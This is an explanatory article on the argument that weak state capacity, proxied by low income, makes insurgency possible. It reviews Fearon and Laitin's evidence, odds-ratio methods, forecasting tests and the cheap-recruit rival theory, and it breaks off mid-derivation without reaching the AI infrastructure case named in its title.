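# Weak State Capacity and Insurgency: The Argument, the Evidence and the Case of AI-Run Infrastructure

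## What are insurgency and state capacity?

Insurgency is a way of fighting a war in which small, lightly armed bands use guerrilla methods against a stronger government, usually from bases in the countryside. They raid and ambush, hide among the population and avoid open battle. State capacity is a state's ability to carry out its decisions across its territory. An influential argument in political science holds that insurgency breaks out chiefly where states are poor, badly administered and absent from the countryside, whatever the grievances of the people who live there.

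James Fearon and David Laitin, political scientists at Stanford University, gave the argument its best-known form. *Ethnicity, Insurgency, and Civil War* (2003) describes insurgency as a "technology of military conflict". The term refers to how rebels fight and leaves open what they want. The method is best known from communist rebellions, but Islamic fundamentalists, ethnic nationalists and rebels who mainly traffic in coca or diamonds have also used it.

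### Civil war and its scale

Definitions of civil war differ in who must be fighting and how many must die. Fearon and Laitin count a conflict as a civil war if agents of a state, or claimants to one, fight an organized nonstate group that wants to take over the government, take power in a region or use force to change policy. The conflict must kill at least 1,000 people in total and an average of at least 100 a year. At least 100 must die on each side, which excludes massacres in which the victims put up no organized resistance. Fearon and Laitin include anticolonial wars and assign them to the empire, so the Algerian war of independence appears as a civil war of France.

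Fearon and Laitin's theory is about insurgency, but their data cover civil wars of all kinds. They connect the two by treating most civil wars of the period as rural guerrilla wars. However, the data would also include a civil war fought between two regular armies.

By these rules, Fearon and Laitin count 127 civil wars in 73 states between 1945 and 1999, with a conservative total of 16.2 million dead. (Their August 2002 draft had 122 wars and the same number of dead.) The 25 wars between states in those years caused about 3.33 million battle deaths. The civil war total is broader because it includes everyone who died as a direct result of the conflicts. The median war between states lasted just under three months and the median civil war about six years.

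Armed conflict has since become more common. *UCDP* (2026), from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program, lists 65 conflicts involving a state in 2025, the most since its records began in 1946. *Conflict trends* (2026), from the Peace Research Institute Oslo, places them in 35 countries. Eight of the 65 were between states. Thirteen reached 1,000 battle deaths within the year, which is Uppsala's threshold for a war and is stricter than 1,000 deaths over a whole conflict. The earlier balance of deaths between civil and interstate wars does not hold every year. The war between Russia and Ukraine accounted for about 62 percent of all battle deaths in 2025.

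### Onset, duration and outcome

Onset is whether a war starts, duration is how long it lasts, and outcome is who wins or what settlement ends it. Somalia shows why researchers need to treat these separately. Rebels defeated Siad Barre's government in 1991, which ended that war in a rebel victory, but the fighting went on. Under Fearon and Laitin's rule, a new war starts when a main party drops out and the others keep fighting, so a second Somali war began the same year. A researcher who saw a single long war would record one fewer onset, a much longer duration and no victory in 1991. Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl trace the differences between lists of civil wars to choices about whether a war belongs to a particular pair of opponents or to the whole country, and about what separates a continuing war from a new one.

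Civil wars accumulated after 1945 because they were slow to end. They broke out at a rate of 2.31 a year, with no significant trend up or down, but ended at a rate of only 1.85 a year. The difference of 0.46 a year adds up over 55 years to about 25 wars, the number still going on in 1999. Anyone who counted wars in progress could easily have mistaken a cause of long wars for a cause of new ones.

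### State capacity

*State Capacity as Power* (Lindvall and Teorell 2016) broadly defines state capacity as the ability "to get things done". It also gives a stricter definition, in which a government adopts a policy, *p*, to bring about an outcome, *y*, and its capacity is the strength of the causal link from *p* to *y*. If two governments adopt the same policy, the one with more capacity is more likely to get the result it wanted. Money and soldiers are resources for this purpose but do not amount to capacity by themselves, since a government with large oil revenues may still have no police in its villages.

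This definition is attractive but awkward for the study of insurgency, because the policies Lindvall and Teorell have in mind include an order to put down a local rebellion. If a state counts as weak because it fails to put down rebellions, the claim that weak states suffer more of them is close to true by definition. Hanson and Sigman avoid this problem in *Leviathan's Latent Dimensions* by looking at what the state's own organizations can do and how far across the territory they can do it. They leave out the effects on society, partly because researchers often want to explain those effects, and partly because a state may have decided not to act.

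Hanson and Sigman identify three dimensions of state capacity. Coercive capacity is the force to defend the borders, keep order and contain threats throughout the territory, or at least to convince rivals that the state could do so. Extractive capacity is the ability to raise revenue, for which a state must reach its people, keep information about them, employ collectors it can trust and punish those who do not pay. Administrative capacity is the ability to make policy, deliver services and regulate commerce, which requires competent officials and good records. In practice the dimensions depend on one another. Taxes pay for the police who make tax collection possible, and both policing and taxation rely on records of who lives where. Some scholars therefore use one dimension, often taxation, as a proxy for state capacity as a whole, which nobody can measure directly.

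Capacity also differs from harshness. In *The autonomous power of the state*, an essay on which much of this literature builds, the sociologist Michael Mann (1984) distinguishes two kinds of state power. Despotic power is the range of things rulers may do without routine negotiation with anyone outside the state. Infrastructural power is the state's capacity to penetrate society and carry out its decisions throughout its territory. Mann illustrates the difference with an imaginary despot, the Red Queen, who can have anyone at hand beheaded but has difficulty reaching subjects who are out of sight. The rulers of a modern democracy cannot order such executions, but the state can tax incomes at source from Alaska to Florida. Because the two kinds of power vary independently, Mann identifies four types of state.

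| | Low infrastructural power | High infrastructural power |
|---|---|---|
| **Low despotic power** | Feudal (medieval Europe) | Bureaucratic (capitalist democracies) |
| **High despotic power** | Imperial (Assyria, Rome) | Authoritarian (Nazi Germany, the Soviet Union) |

The imperial type matters most for insurgency, because a government of that type can be brutal wherever its soldiers are but have little control elsewhere. Mann lists the techniques that have extended the reach of states: a central division of labor, literacy, coinage with standard weights and measures, and faster communication and transport. Societies as a whole acquire these techniques, so a road or a telegraph line does not necessarily shift the balance of power between a government and the people it governs.

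### Power and distance

In 1962 the economist Kenneth Boulding proposed that a country is strongest at its home base and grows weaker as it moves away. He called this decline the loss-of-strength gradient. *Risk Distance* (Demarest, Welch and Bartles, 2016) reproduces his diagram, in which two countries sit on a line and a slope from each shows how much military power it can use at every point. Boulding had wars between countries in mind, but *Dude, Where's My Conflict?* (Buhaug, 2010) applies the idea to civil war. On this reasoning, battles should occur where the two sides can use similar amounts of power, and where one side is far stronger, the other should give in without a fight.

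Some invented numbers illustrate the rule. Suppose a government has a strength of 100 in its capital and loses 10 for every 100 kilometers it travels. Rebels based 900 kilometers away have a strength of 30 at their base and lose it at the same rate as they advance. At 800 kilometers from the capital, the two sides are equal, with 20 each. Beyond that point the rebels are stronger, even though the government's strength in its capital is more than three times theirs at their base. Now suppose better roads cut the government's loss to 5 per 100 kilometers, while its strength in the capital stays at 100. It then reaches the rebel base with 55 against 30 and is stronger than the rebels everywhere.

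Geography made much of Africa hard to govern. "The Challenge of State-Building in Africa", the opening chapter of Jeffrey Herbst's book on African states (Herbst 2000), begins with population density. In 1975 sub-Saharan Africa had 13.6 people per square kilometer, about as many as Europe had in 1500. When people live far apart, a government has to pay for more roads and officials to control the same number of them. Rapids and seasonal shallows block most of the rivers. A single West African country may run from coast through forest to near-desert, and each zone requires different methods of rule.

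European rulers eventually raised taxes, conscripted soldiers and placed officials in every community because a neighbor might seize any province that the capital did not hold. African rulers seldom faced that threat. Precolonial armies fought mainly for people and treasure, since land was plentiful, and colonial and independent governments alike worked hard to prevent wars of conquest. The colonial powers also wanted good connections with Europe, so by 1900, 28 of the 44 colonial capitals were on the coast. Colonial officials ran Mauritania from Saint-Louis, which was outside its borders.

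*Politics of state scarcity* describes how people in northern Ghana experienced the state's absence. For most of the twentieth century, the roads around the town of Lawra were so poor that residents called the area "overseas" and joked about "going to Ghana". Successive governments had chosen to do little there because the north offered little wealth to extract and posed little political threat.

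### Recognized states without a countryside

At independence, new governments took over these territories with officials spread as thinly as before. Herbst argues that the nationalist movements of the 1950s and 1960s were largely urban and inherited states that were also largely urban, with few links to the rural majority. Many governments extended their administration after independence, but during the long economic crisis that began in the late 1970s, tax collectors, census takers and agricultural advisers disappeared again from many rural areas.

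In an earlier age, such a state might have lost its outlying provinces to a rival. But the newly independent states kept the colonial boundaries and defended them together, according to a summary of Herbst's book by GSDRC, a research service on development. Those boundaries marked how far the colonizers thought power should extend, whereas precolonial boundaries had marked how far a ruler's power did extend. In *Why Africa's Weak States Persist*, Jackson and Rosberg (1982) conclude that the international society of states did most to keep these countries in existence, since many had no effective national government. Their essay *Sovereignty and underdevelopment* uses the term "empirical statehood" only for a political structure with enough authority and power to govern its territory and people. A country can lack this and still have juridical statehood, which is standing in the eyes of other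 states. At independence, a government acquired legal title to every village inside its borders, but police posts and tax registers would take decades to build.

In *Statehood Without Capacity*, Spruk (2026) models how the gap between recognition and capacity can last. Outsiders grant recognition, often for reasons that have little to do with how well a government administers the country. But capacity has to come from local elites, who must give up private armed followings and patronage to create it, and foreign aid softens the consequences of refusing. As a result, recognition can grow without any growth in capacity. Spruk applies the model mainly to Palestine, so it offers a mechanism but no direct evidence about Africa in the 1960s.

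Herbst's argument about geography explains only some of the world's absent states. South Asia had about 100 people per square kilometer in 1975, as many as Europe, yet by Fearon and Laitin's count civil wars broke out more often in Asia than in any other region. Control of the countryside did not guarantee peace either. Settler governments in southern Africa controlled it far more thoroughly than other colonial governments did, yet that was where independence took a war. Herbst's explanation is that those governments had both the motive and the means to fight for power.

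### Odds and fixed effects

Much of the evidence on weak states and war consists of odds ratios, which are easy to misread. The usual unit is the country-year, one country observed for one year. Fearon and Laitin's data contain 127 war onsets in 6,610 country-years, a probability of 1.92 percent. The odds are the ratio of country-years with an onset to those without one, which is 127 to 6,483, or about 1 to 51.

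An odds ratio is one group's odds divided by another's. Suppose that 1,000 country-years of weak states contain 30 onsets and 1,000 country-years of strong states contain 10. The odds are 30/970 and 10/990, and the ratio between them is 3.06. Because onsets are rare, the risk is also about three times as high in weak states. The odds ratio and the ratio of risks differ more when events are common. If the probabilities were 60 and 30 percent, the risk would be twice as high but the odds ratio would be 3.5. The yearly risk can also be small even when the ratio is large. The weak states in this example have a 3 percent risk of an onset in any given year, though over ten years the risk of at least one is about 26 percent, compared with 10 percent for the strong states.

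Researchers usually estimate odds ratios with a logistic regression, which weighs several factors at once:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …

Here *p* is the probability of an onset and each *x* is a factor such as income or population. Raising *x*₁ by one unit while the others stay the same multiplies the odds by *e* to the power *b*₁.

Such a regression can still mislead when countries differ in lasting ways that nobody has measured. Suppose we follow two countries for 50 years. In the first, income per head is $1,000 for 25 years and $2,000 for the next 25, and two wars start in each half. In the second, income rises from $10,000 to $20,000 at the same point, and one war starts in each half. Comparing the two countries suggests that higher income prevents war, since the richer one has half as many wars. But within each country, income doubled and the number of wars stayed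 the same. Some lasting feature of the first country, such as its mountains or its colonial past, may have made it both poor and prone to war.

Country fixed effects are a statistical method that compares each country only with itself over time, which removes every lasting difference between countries, measured or not. When the suspected cause changes slowly, as state capacity often does, the method discards most of the variation that could show an effect. The common version for yes-or-no outcomes also drops countries that never have an onset, which would be more than half of the 161 countries in Fearon and Laitin's data.

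## Why would a weak state make insurgency possible?

After the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia broke up, many journalists, policy makers and scholars blamed civil war on ethnic and religious hatred. Fearon and Laitin argued against this view in their 2003 article and divided it into two schools. Perennialists think the cultural differences between ethnic groups are old and deep, and make peace within a country difficult. Modernists, such as the philosopher Ernest Gellner, think ethnic nationalism has existed for 500 years at most. They argue that people in a modern economy get ahead by sharing the culture of the group that dominates the state, and that a minority that cannot advance this way may start a nationalist movement.

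The two schools disagree about history, but both imply that more diverse countries should have more civil wars. The political scientist Donald Horowitz expected conflict to be worst where an ethnic majority can outvote a large minority at every election. He expected less of it in very diverse countries, where small groups have to form coalitions. Scholars writing during the Cold War had instead attributed civil war to economic inequality or to anger at the broken promises of modernization.

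Fearon and Laitin accept that grievances often motivate rebels, but they argue that grievances are too common to be a good guide to where a war will break out. Many countries are unequal or have angry minorities, and most of them are at peace in any given year. Fearon and Laitin look instead to the conditions that allow a small armed band to survive.

### How a small band survives

Insurgents are weak, at least at first. In many wars that killed thousands of civilians, the active rebels numbered in the hundreds or low thousands. Even in Kashmir and Algeria, which Fearon and Laitin treat as relatively big cases in their 2002 draft, there were rarely more than 10,000. They estimate that 500 to 2,000 active guerrillas can sustain a long and destructive war under the right conditions. If a war needs only 1,000 guerrillas in a country of ten million, or one person in 10,000, the average level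 of grievance hardly matters.

A force of this size cannot fight in the open. If the government knew who the rebels were and where to find them, it could kill or capture them fairly easily. Fearon and Laitin think even states with poor armies could do this. The rebels therefore have to hide. Mountains with few roads help, and so does a border they can slip across. But they need recruits, money and supplies, and getting these brings them into contact with people who could report them. Their survival depends on denunciation, which is when a civilian gives the authorities information about rebels.

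Fearon and Laitin argue that rebels need local knowledge, meaning information about who is doing what in each village, because it makes their threats against informers believable. Villagers' sympathy helps the rebels but is not essential, whereas much earlier scholarship held that villagers keep quiet out of ethnic or class solidarity. Ethnic rebels often threaten members of their own group and use extreme violence against them, so an ethnic insurgency does not prove that the group as a whole wants to fight. Many villagers are mainly trying to survive while soldiers use violence to get information and rebels use it to punish informers.

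A simple inequality, which is not in the article, captures the villager's position. Suppose that informing brings a benefit *b*, such as a reward or the removal of the rebels. The rebels find out with probability *q* and then inflict a loss *L*. Informing pays only if

*b* > *qL*

If *b* is 10 and *L* is 100, the villager gains by informing only when *q*, the chance of discovery, is below one in ten. In a small village where everyone sees who talks to the patrol, the chance may be far higher. Sympathy for the rebels lowers *b*, since a supporter does not want them caught. But when *qL* is large enough, even a villager who hates the rebels stays silent. A permanent police post can change this by protecting informers, which lowers *L*, or by giving them a discreet way to talk, which lowers *q*.

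The same reasoning explains why insurgents prefer the countryside. In a city, people can denounce rebels anonymously. In a 1999 paper comparing ethnic minorities, Fearon and Laitin found that groups without a rural base were far less likely to be in violent conflict with the state, even after controlling for other features of the group and the country.

Fearon and Laitin conclude that a new insurgency's prospects depend above all on the government's police and army and on how far its institutions reach into rural areas. Counterinsurgents have to separate active rebels from everyone else without ruining civilians' lives. Even well-equipped forces have failed at this, including those of the United States in Vietnam, the Soviet Union in Afghanistan and Britain in its early years in Northern Ireland. For a poor and badly organized state, the problem seems "nearly insoluble". Its commanders may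 rob and kill because the government cannot restrain them, or the government may let soldiers loot instead of paying them. A weak state thus fails to catch the first few hundred rebels, and its brutal, indiscriminate retaliation then drives civilians to join them.

Vietnam and Afghanistan fit the argument, but they show how wars were fought after they began, and the article's statistics cover only whether wars start. The statistics also don't test the central link in the mechanism, that a government knows less about its villages than the rebels do, because Fearon and Laitin had no measure of that gap. For that link they rely on studies of particular wars, such as Norma Kriger's on Zimbabwe and Stathis Kalyvas's on Algeria and Greece. The statistics test a broader implication, that wars should start more often where states are likely to be weak.

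### The income result

The analysis covers 161 countries, all those with at least half a million people in 1990, from 1945 to 1999. The outcome is coded 1 for a country-year in which a civil war starts and 0 for every other, including years when an older war continues. A logistic regression estimates how the odds of an onset vary with income per head, population, terrain and other factors. It uses the previous year's income so that economic damage from a war's first year is not mistaken for a cause of the war. The main models omit the 13 anticolonial wars because Fearon and Laitin could only roughly estimate the incomes of whole empires.

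Fearon and Laitin use income per head as their main proxy for state capacity. Richer states can pay for better police, soldiers and administrators, and they tend to have more roads and officials in the countryside. Fearon and Laitin find that $1,000 less in income per head, in 1985 dollars, is associated with 41 percent greater odds of a civil war starting in any given year. (The figure was 45 percent in their 2002 draft, which used slightly different data.) With the other variables held at their medians, the risk over ten years falls steeply as income rises.

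| Country's place in the income ranking | Income per head | Risk of an onset over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | $573 | 18% |
| Median | $1,995 | 11% |
| 90th percentile | $9,505 | 1% |

These risks follow from the regression coefficient, which is −0.344 for each $1,000. The poor country and the median country are $1,422 apart, so the odds ratio between them should be

*e*^(0.344 × 1.422) = *e*^0.489 ≈ 1.63

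To check this against the table, we convert each ten-year risk *P* to a yearly risk, 1 − (1 − *P*)^(1/10), which is 1.96 percent for the poor country and 1.16 percent for the median one. The odds ratio between those is 1.71, which differs from 1.63 because the published risks are rounded to whole percentages. The draft has ten-year risks of 17.7 and 10.7 percent, at incomes of $579 and $2,043, and a coefficient of −0.377. That coefficient implies an odds ratio of 1.74 between those incomes, and the risks imply 1.73.

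Fearon and Laitin tested whether income matters only because it separates the West, which might be peaceful for reasons of culture or history, from other countries. When they added a variable for Western countries, the coefficient on income shrank only to −0.28. Among the former colonies of Africa, the Middle East and Asia, $1,000 less income per person still went with 34 percent greater odds of a new civil war. Income also mattered far more than ethnic makeup. A diverse country at the 80th percentile of income had about a 5 percent chance of a new civil war within five years, compared with 15 percent for a homogeneous country at the 20th percentile.

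The result is less secure when the comparison is within countries. With country fixed effects, the coefficient shrinks to −0.24 and is no longer statistically significant (*p* = 0.16). If income is measured on a logarithmic scale instead, the coefficient is −0.78, the same as in the ordinary model, and is significant (*p* = 0.02). This means that doubling a country's income cuts the odds of an onset by about 42 percent. The logarithm is arguably the better scale, since an extra $1,000 matters much more to a poor country than to a rich one. But because the finding depends on the choice of scale, it needs confirmation from other data.

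The median country's income roughly doubled between 1950 and 1999, which should have cut its odds of a civil war starting by about 35 percent. Yet wars kept breaking out at much the same rate. After controlling for other factors, Fearon and Laitin find that the odds rose by about 2 percent a year, or about 2.6-fold over the period. They do not know why, but their guesses are that some countries stayed poor while others grew, that small arms became easier to get, and that knowledge of how to run an insurgency spread. If either of the last two is right, rebels were growing stronger at the same time as states.

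### Other signs of a weak state

Several other conditions should also tilt the balance toward rebels, and most of them do go with more onsets.

| Condition | Compared with | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| First two years of independence | Later years | Odds 5.25 times as high |
| Large change of regime in the past three years | No such change | Odds 67% higher |
| Regime that mixes democracy and autocracy | Full autocracy | Odds 68% higher |
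| Fuel provides over a third of export revenue | Median country without such exports | Ten-year risk of 21%, against 10% |
| Population of 56.3 million | Population of 1.4 million | Ten-year risk of 16.4%, against 6.4% |
| About half the land is mountainous | No mountains | Ten-year risk of 13.2%, against 6.5% |

Civil war is especially likely just after independence, when a government loses the imperial power's soldiers and has to rely on its own untested army. The median country has an 11 percent chance of a civil war in its first two years, about the same as it would otherwise face over ten. Independence is a useful test because it suddenly weakens the state while the country's mountains and ethnic groups stay the same. But it also leaves open who will rule, so some of these wars may have more to do with a contest for power than with weak policing.

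Fearon and Laitin make a similar argument about the empires themselves. The European powers had ruled diverse and scattered colonies for many years before the Second World War with fairly little active rebellion. The war then drained the imperial states, and the new United Nations system favored independence, but discrimination did not suddenly get worse after 1945.

Oil exporters have weaker states than other countries with similar incomes, because a government funded by oil revenue has less need of a bureaucracy that can tax people throughout the country. Oil also makes the state a more valuable prize. The economists Paul Collier and Anke Hoeffler had offered a different explanation, that raw material exports give rebels something to loot. In a later paper, *Primary Commodity Exports and Civil War*, Fearon argues that oil is not an easy source of start-up money for rebels. He finds that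 data on whether governments honor contracts and whether investors fear expropriation are consistent with oil producers having weak states for their income, though these data measure a state's reach into the countryside only indirectly.

Population is harder to interpret because a large country needs more layers of officials to keep track of its villages but also has more potential recruits. The 1,000-death threshold for civil war probably also contributes to the link between population and civil war, because a conflict will reach it more easily in India than in Botswana. Fearon and Laitin find no evidence that a country's risk rises as its own population grows.

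Fearon and Laitin argue that a ruler who could establish full autocracy would have done so, and that a mixture of democratic and autocratic features often means no one is firmly in control. The evidence for this is fragile. The classification comes from Polity, a data set that scores regimes from −10 for full autocracy to 10 for full democracy, and its coders may move a regime toward the middle because violence has already begun. In that case, the middling score would be an early sign of the war rather than a cause of it. The effect of mixed regimes on civil war also falls just short of statistical significance when Fearon and Laitin treat periods of collapsed government differently.

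If a strong state prevents war, military support from abroad should also prevent it. Until the late 1980s, France was ready to send immediate military support to friendly rulers in its former African colonies. Before 1990, the 16 former French colonies south of the Sahara had three civil war onsets, or 0.65 per 100 country-years, while the other 25 countries in the region had 17, or 2.4 per 100. Former French colonies in general were no more peaceful than other countries, which suggests that the difference came from French military support rather than French law and administration. In the full model, the odds of war were almost three times lower for the former French colonies in the region, but with so few wars the difference is not statistically significant (*p* = 0.11). The draft estimated a fourfold reduction, but it counted only two onsets in these countries because it did not include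 the Casamance war in Senegal.

The pattern was even clearer in Eastern Europe, where the Soviet Union was ready to intervene. No civil wars began in the bloc before 1991, so the regression cannot estimate a coefficient for its countries. The absence of civil wars fits the argument, though the communist governments' own intrusive police forces may also explain it.

### Diversity, democracy and inequality

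The measures of diversity and grievance predicted civil war much less well. Fearon and Laitin measure ethnic diversity mainly by the probability that two people picked at random belong to different ethnolinguistic groups. On its own, this measure is strongly related to civil war, but the relationship disappears once they control for income. The size of the largest group and the number of languages are no better as predictors. Countries where an ethnic majority faces a sizable minority, which Horowitz had worried about, were also at no greater risk.

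Diversity does not predict even the wars in which fighters mobilized along ethnic lines. Religious diversity is statistically significant in one model of ethnic wars, but the result weakens when Fearon and Laitin stop counting the ambiguous cases as ethnic.

Fearon and Laitin acknowledge that diversity might still cause war indirectly, by keeping a country poor or its state weak, and that controlling for income hides any such effect. They reply that the violence would still come about through insurgency. The estimate for ethnic diversity is also imprecise, so a moderate direct effect remains possible. The 95 percent confidence interval for a move from complete homogeneity to complete diversity runs from 43 percent lower odds of war to about 2.4 times the odds.

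Civil wars began no less often in democracies than in other countries with the same income, and respect for civil liberties made no significant difference. Countries that discriminated against minority religions or regional languages were at no greater risk. Fearon and Laitin also found no link with income inequality, but the inequality data were poor and covered only 108 countries, so they say only that there seems to be no powerful relationship.

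All of these variables measure grievance indirectly. Researchers find it hard to observe how aggrieved people are except through the rebellions they want to explain, so Fearon and Laitin use conditions that ought to produce grievances. A national average can also miss intense resentment in one region. None of the variables shows which ethnic groups a government excludes from power. Later research tried to fill that gap.

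### How robust is the model?

The results could depend on which conflicts count as civil wars, so Fearon and Laitin repeated their analysis with three other lists. The lists differ greatly. Only 53 of the 93 wars that the Correlates of War project contributes to the sample start in the same year as a war on Fearon and Laitin's own list. The estimates for income, population and most of the other conditions nevertheless stay much the same. They also change little when Fearon and Laitin drop the 30 conflicts that killed fewer than 5,000 people. By contrast, when Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl repeated several other studies with their own list of wars, they found that several important results depended heavily on how the wars were coded.

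The choice of control variables can matter just as much. In *Sensitivity Analysis of Empirical Results on Civil War Onset*, Hegre and Sambanis (2006) tested 88 variables from the literature with many different sets of controls, while keeping the definition of civil war and the period the same. Low income, large population, recent political instability, mixed regimes and rough terrain were consistently associated with civil war onset. So were small armed forces, which are a more direct sign of a weak state than low income. Ethnic difference was robust only for lower-level armed conflict. This supports Fearon and Laitin on large wars, but it also suggests ethnic division may help start the smaller conflicts from which some large wars grow.

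A robust risk factor can still be poor at predicting where the next war will start. Ward, Greenhill and Bakke (2010) argue in *The perils of policy by p-value* that researchers had found many statistically significant relationships but could seldom anticipate actual conflicts. This is partly because wars start so rarely that, even for a country at high risk, the best forecast for any single year is usually peace.

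Ward, Metternich and colleagues (2013), in *Learning from the Past and Stepping into the Future*, tried to forecast civil wars from 2000 to 2009 with Fearon and Laitin's model. They took each country's estimated risk in 1999 and accumulated it year by year until a war began. Nigeria's accumulated risk, for example, rose from 15 percent in 2000 to 54 percent in 2004, when a war began there. They treated the model as forecasting war whenever the accumulated risk passed a chosen threshold.

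| Threshold | Onsets forecast, out of 40 | False alarms, out of 1,270 country-years without an onset |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 0 |
| 30% | 2 | 29 |
| 10% | 15 | 245 |
| 5% | 24 | 495 |

At the 10 percent threshold, the model raised 260 alarms, and about 6 percent of them were correct. That is roughly twice the onset rate for all country-years, so the model has some predictive value, but its alarms are wrong too often to plan around. Kenya, Romania and Tanzania had high accumulated risks and no onset. In a 2012 draft, Ward and colleagues compare the model to a medical test that misses most of the sick and sends many healthy people for treatment.

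The test is harsh. An accumulated risk of 54 percent in 2004 is the chance that a war has started at some point since 2000, but the scoring treats it as a forecast for 2004 alone. A country that stays above the threshold through eight peaceful years therefore produces eight false alarms. The forecasts also don't account for anything that changed after 1999. The 40 onsets come from Uppsala's data, which has about four a year for that decade. Fearon and Laitin's list averages 2.31 a year, so the model probably had to predict smaller conflicts than those it was built on. Ward and colleagues themselves point out that Fearon and Laitin were not trying to forecast.

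Later models did better by using more detailed and recent information. Ward and colleagues built one that forecasts crises month by month, up to six months ahead, and accounts for each country's social and geographic connections. They report high accuracy, with few missed crises or false alarms. Forecasting over such a short period is easier in one respect, because trouble is often visible a few months before a crisis. The model also does not explain why some countries are at risk for decades.

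Researchers still disagree about how much theory helps in forecasting civil war. Blair and Sambanis reported that a model built on theory could forecast it better than one built on lasting features of countries, such as their wealth. Beger, Morgan and Ward (2021) found several important mistakes in that work and disputed its main finding in *Reassessing the Role of Theory and Machine Learning in Forecasting Civil Conflict*.

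### What does income stand for?

None of these tests shows why poor countries have more civil wars. Fearon and Laitin give three possible reasons. Poor states have weaker police, armies and administrations, their countryside has fewer roads and officials, and poor young men have less to lose by joining the rebels. Many economists prefer the third explanation to the ones based on state weakness.

Fearon and Laitin believe that the state's weakness and absence from the countryside account for most of the effect. As evidence, they point out that income predicts onset better than the share of young men in the population or the rate of male secondary schooling does. If cheap recruits were the main reason, one might expect those two measures to be better predictors. But countries with many young men also tend to be poor, which makes the effects hard to separate, and Fearon and Laitin call the evidence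 consistent with their view "though not definitive". They admit that "it is difficult to find measures to distinguish among these three mechanisms". Their data contain no direct measure of policing, tax collection or the presence of officials in villages.

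## Does low income mark a weak state or cheap recruits?

Some economists attribute civil war in poor countries to cheap recruits. They argue from the opportunity cost of rebellion, which is what a young man could have earned if he hadn't joined an armed band, and which is low where wages are low or work is scarce. Samuel Bazzi and Christopher Blattman note in the working paper *Economic Shocks and Conflict* that governments, armies and aid agencies rely on this idea when they set up youth employment programs. If Fearon and Laitin are right that low income mainly marks a weak state, police and roads should do more than jobs to prevent war.

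### The case for cheap recruits

*Greed and grievance in civil war* (Collier and Hoeffler 2004) makes the best-known case for the theory. Like Fearon and Laitin, Collier and Hoeffler think motives for rebellion are too common to explain why civil wars are rare. In their view, the difference is whether rebels can afford to build an army, which depends on how much money they can raise and how much their recruits cost.

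Because non-economists tend to find the second point fanciful, Collier and Hoeffler offer an example from the Russian civil war. About four million men deserted from the Red and White armies, and the desertion rate was ten times higher in summer than in winter. Most of the soldiers were peasants, who gave up far more income by staying in the army at harvest time. The example shows that soldiers respond to the income they forgo, but these men were deserting during a war, and the theory is about how wars start.

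Collier and Hoeffler divided the years from 1960 to 1999 into five-year periods and statistically compared the periods in which a civil war began with those that stayed peaceful. They used three proxies for the income a recruit gives up.

| | War began | No war |
|---|---|---|
| Income per head | $1,645 | $4,219 |
| Male secondary school enrollment | 30% | 44% |
| Yearly growth in income per head over the previous five years | −0.2% | 1.7% |

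All three proxies also predict war in regressions with other controls. The coefficient on the logarithm of income is −0.837, so doubling a country's income multiplies the odds of a war by

*e*^(−0.837 × ln 2) ≈ 0.56

That is a fall of 44 percent, almost the same as the 42 percent that Fearon and Laitin's logarithmic model implies. Ten percentage points more male schooling goes with 22 percent lower odds, and one percentage point more growth with 11 percent lower odds. The two teams used different lists of wars and different controls and found much the same relationship between income and war, but they disagree about what it means.

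Collier and Hoeffler acknowledge that their proxies have other interpretations. Low income could be a grievance, and education might reduce the risk of war by changing attitudes. They also count a weak government as an opportunity for rebels, but they infer it from mountains, forests and scattered populations and have no data on police or officials. A critique titled *The Frightful Inadequacy of Most of the Statistics* objects that they try to determine rebels' motives without studying any rebels. Collier and Hoeffler concede that they cannot observe motives, but the objection also applies to their argument about the cost of recruits, since their data do not show what any rebel was paid or had earned before.

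### One correlation, two causes

A simple wage comparison shows why the two readings are so hard to separate. Suppose a young man earns a wage *w*, and rebels offer him *r* in pay, food and loot. The government catches or kills rebels with probability *k*, which would cost him *D*. He joins if

*r* > *w* + *kD*

Suppose the rebels offer $1,200 a year and *D* is worth $3,000 to him. The table shows the least he would accept in four imaginary countries.

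| | Weak police (*k* = 10%) | Strong police (*k* = 60%) |
|---|---|---|
| **Wage of $500** | $800 | $2,300 |
| **Wage of $2,000** | $2,300 | $3,800 |

A potential recruit who joins a rebellion only where wages are low and police are weak would stay home if his wage rose to $2,000, or if policing improved while his wage stayed the same. However, most poor countries have weak police and most rich ones have strong police, so a researcher who compares them sees more rebellion in the poor ones but cannot tell whether wages or police made the difference.

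To separate the effect of a weak state from that of cheap recruits, researchers need a measure that reflects only one of them, or an event that changes only one. Such measures and events have proved hard to find.

### Schools, young men and roads

Fearon and Laitin's finding that income predicts war better than male schooling or the share of young men is only weak evidence against the cheap-recruit theory. The coefficient on the share of males aged 15 to 24 was positive, as the theory predicts, but very uncertain (*p* = 0.21). When a regression includes closely related variables, the one measured most accurately often appears to be the best predictor, whether or not it is the real cause. Schooling also reflects the strength of the state, because a government that can run secondary schools in the countryside probably has police there too.

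Collier and Hoeffler got a different result for schooling, which fitted their data slightly better than income did. They never put both in the same model, because the two have a correlation of 0.8. Their schooling model also covers only 46 of their 79 wars, since economic data are often missing for poor countries at war. Fearon and Laitin, who estimated many of the missing incomes from energy use, suspect that missing data explain some of the differences between the two teams' results.

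Helge Holtermann compares the two explanations more directly in *Explaining the Development–Civil War Relationship* (2012). He argues that state reach, meaning how far officials, police and services are present and effective, affects rebels' ability to recruit as well as to hide. Where the state is absent, rebels can take control of remote settlements and then persuade, threaten, organize and reward the people there. Rebels who can do all this may not need recruits who are desperate for money.

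Holtermann tested the two explanations on 133 countries from 1989 to 2006. He measured state reach by the density of roads and telephones and the share of people living in towns, and poverty by the average income of the poorest tenth of the population. Countries with civil wars stood out more for low state reach than for deep poverty. The link between national income and war disappeared when he controlled for state reach but remained strong when he controlled for poverty.

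We would expect this pattern if income is a proxy for the presence of the state. But roads, telephones and towns are also signs of a developed economy, and a town offers young men better-paid work as well as more police. The income of the poorest tenth may also be a poor measure of what recruits could otherwise earn, since rebels need not recruit from the very poorest. Holtermann's results favor Fearon and Laitin's reading that low income marks a weak state, but they don't rule out that it matters because it makes recruits cheap.

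### Why poverty and a bad harvest differ

The cheap-recruit theory also has a gap in its logic. Poverty lowers what a rebel gives up by fighting, but it also lowers what he can win, as Blattman and Miguel (2009) point out in *Civil War*, a review of the field. They credit Fearon with showing that the two effects can cancel out.

A stripped-down version shows how. Suppose average income is *y*, the rebels win with probability *p*, and victory brings each fighter *s* times average income, because the state they capture lives off taxes on those incomes. Fighting pays if

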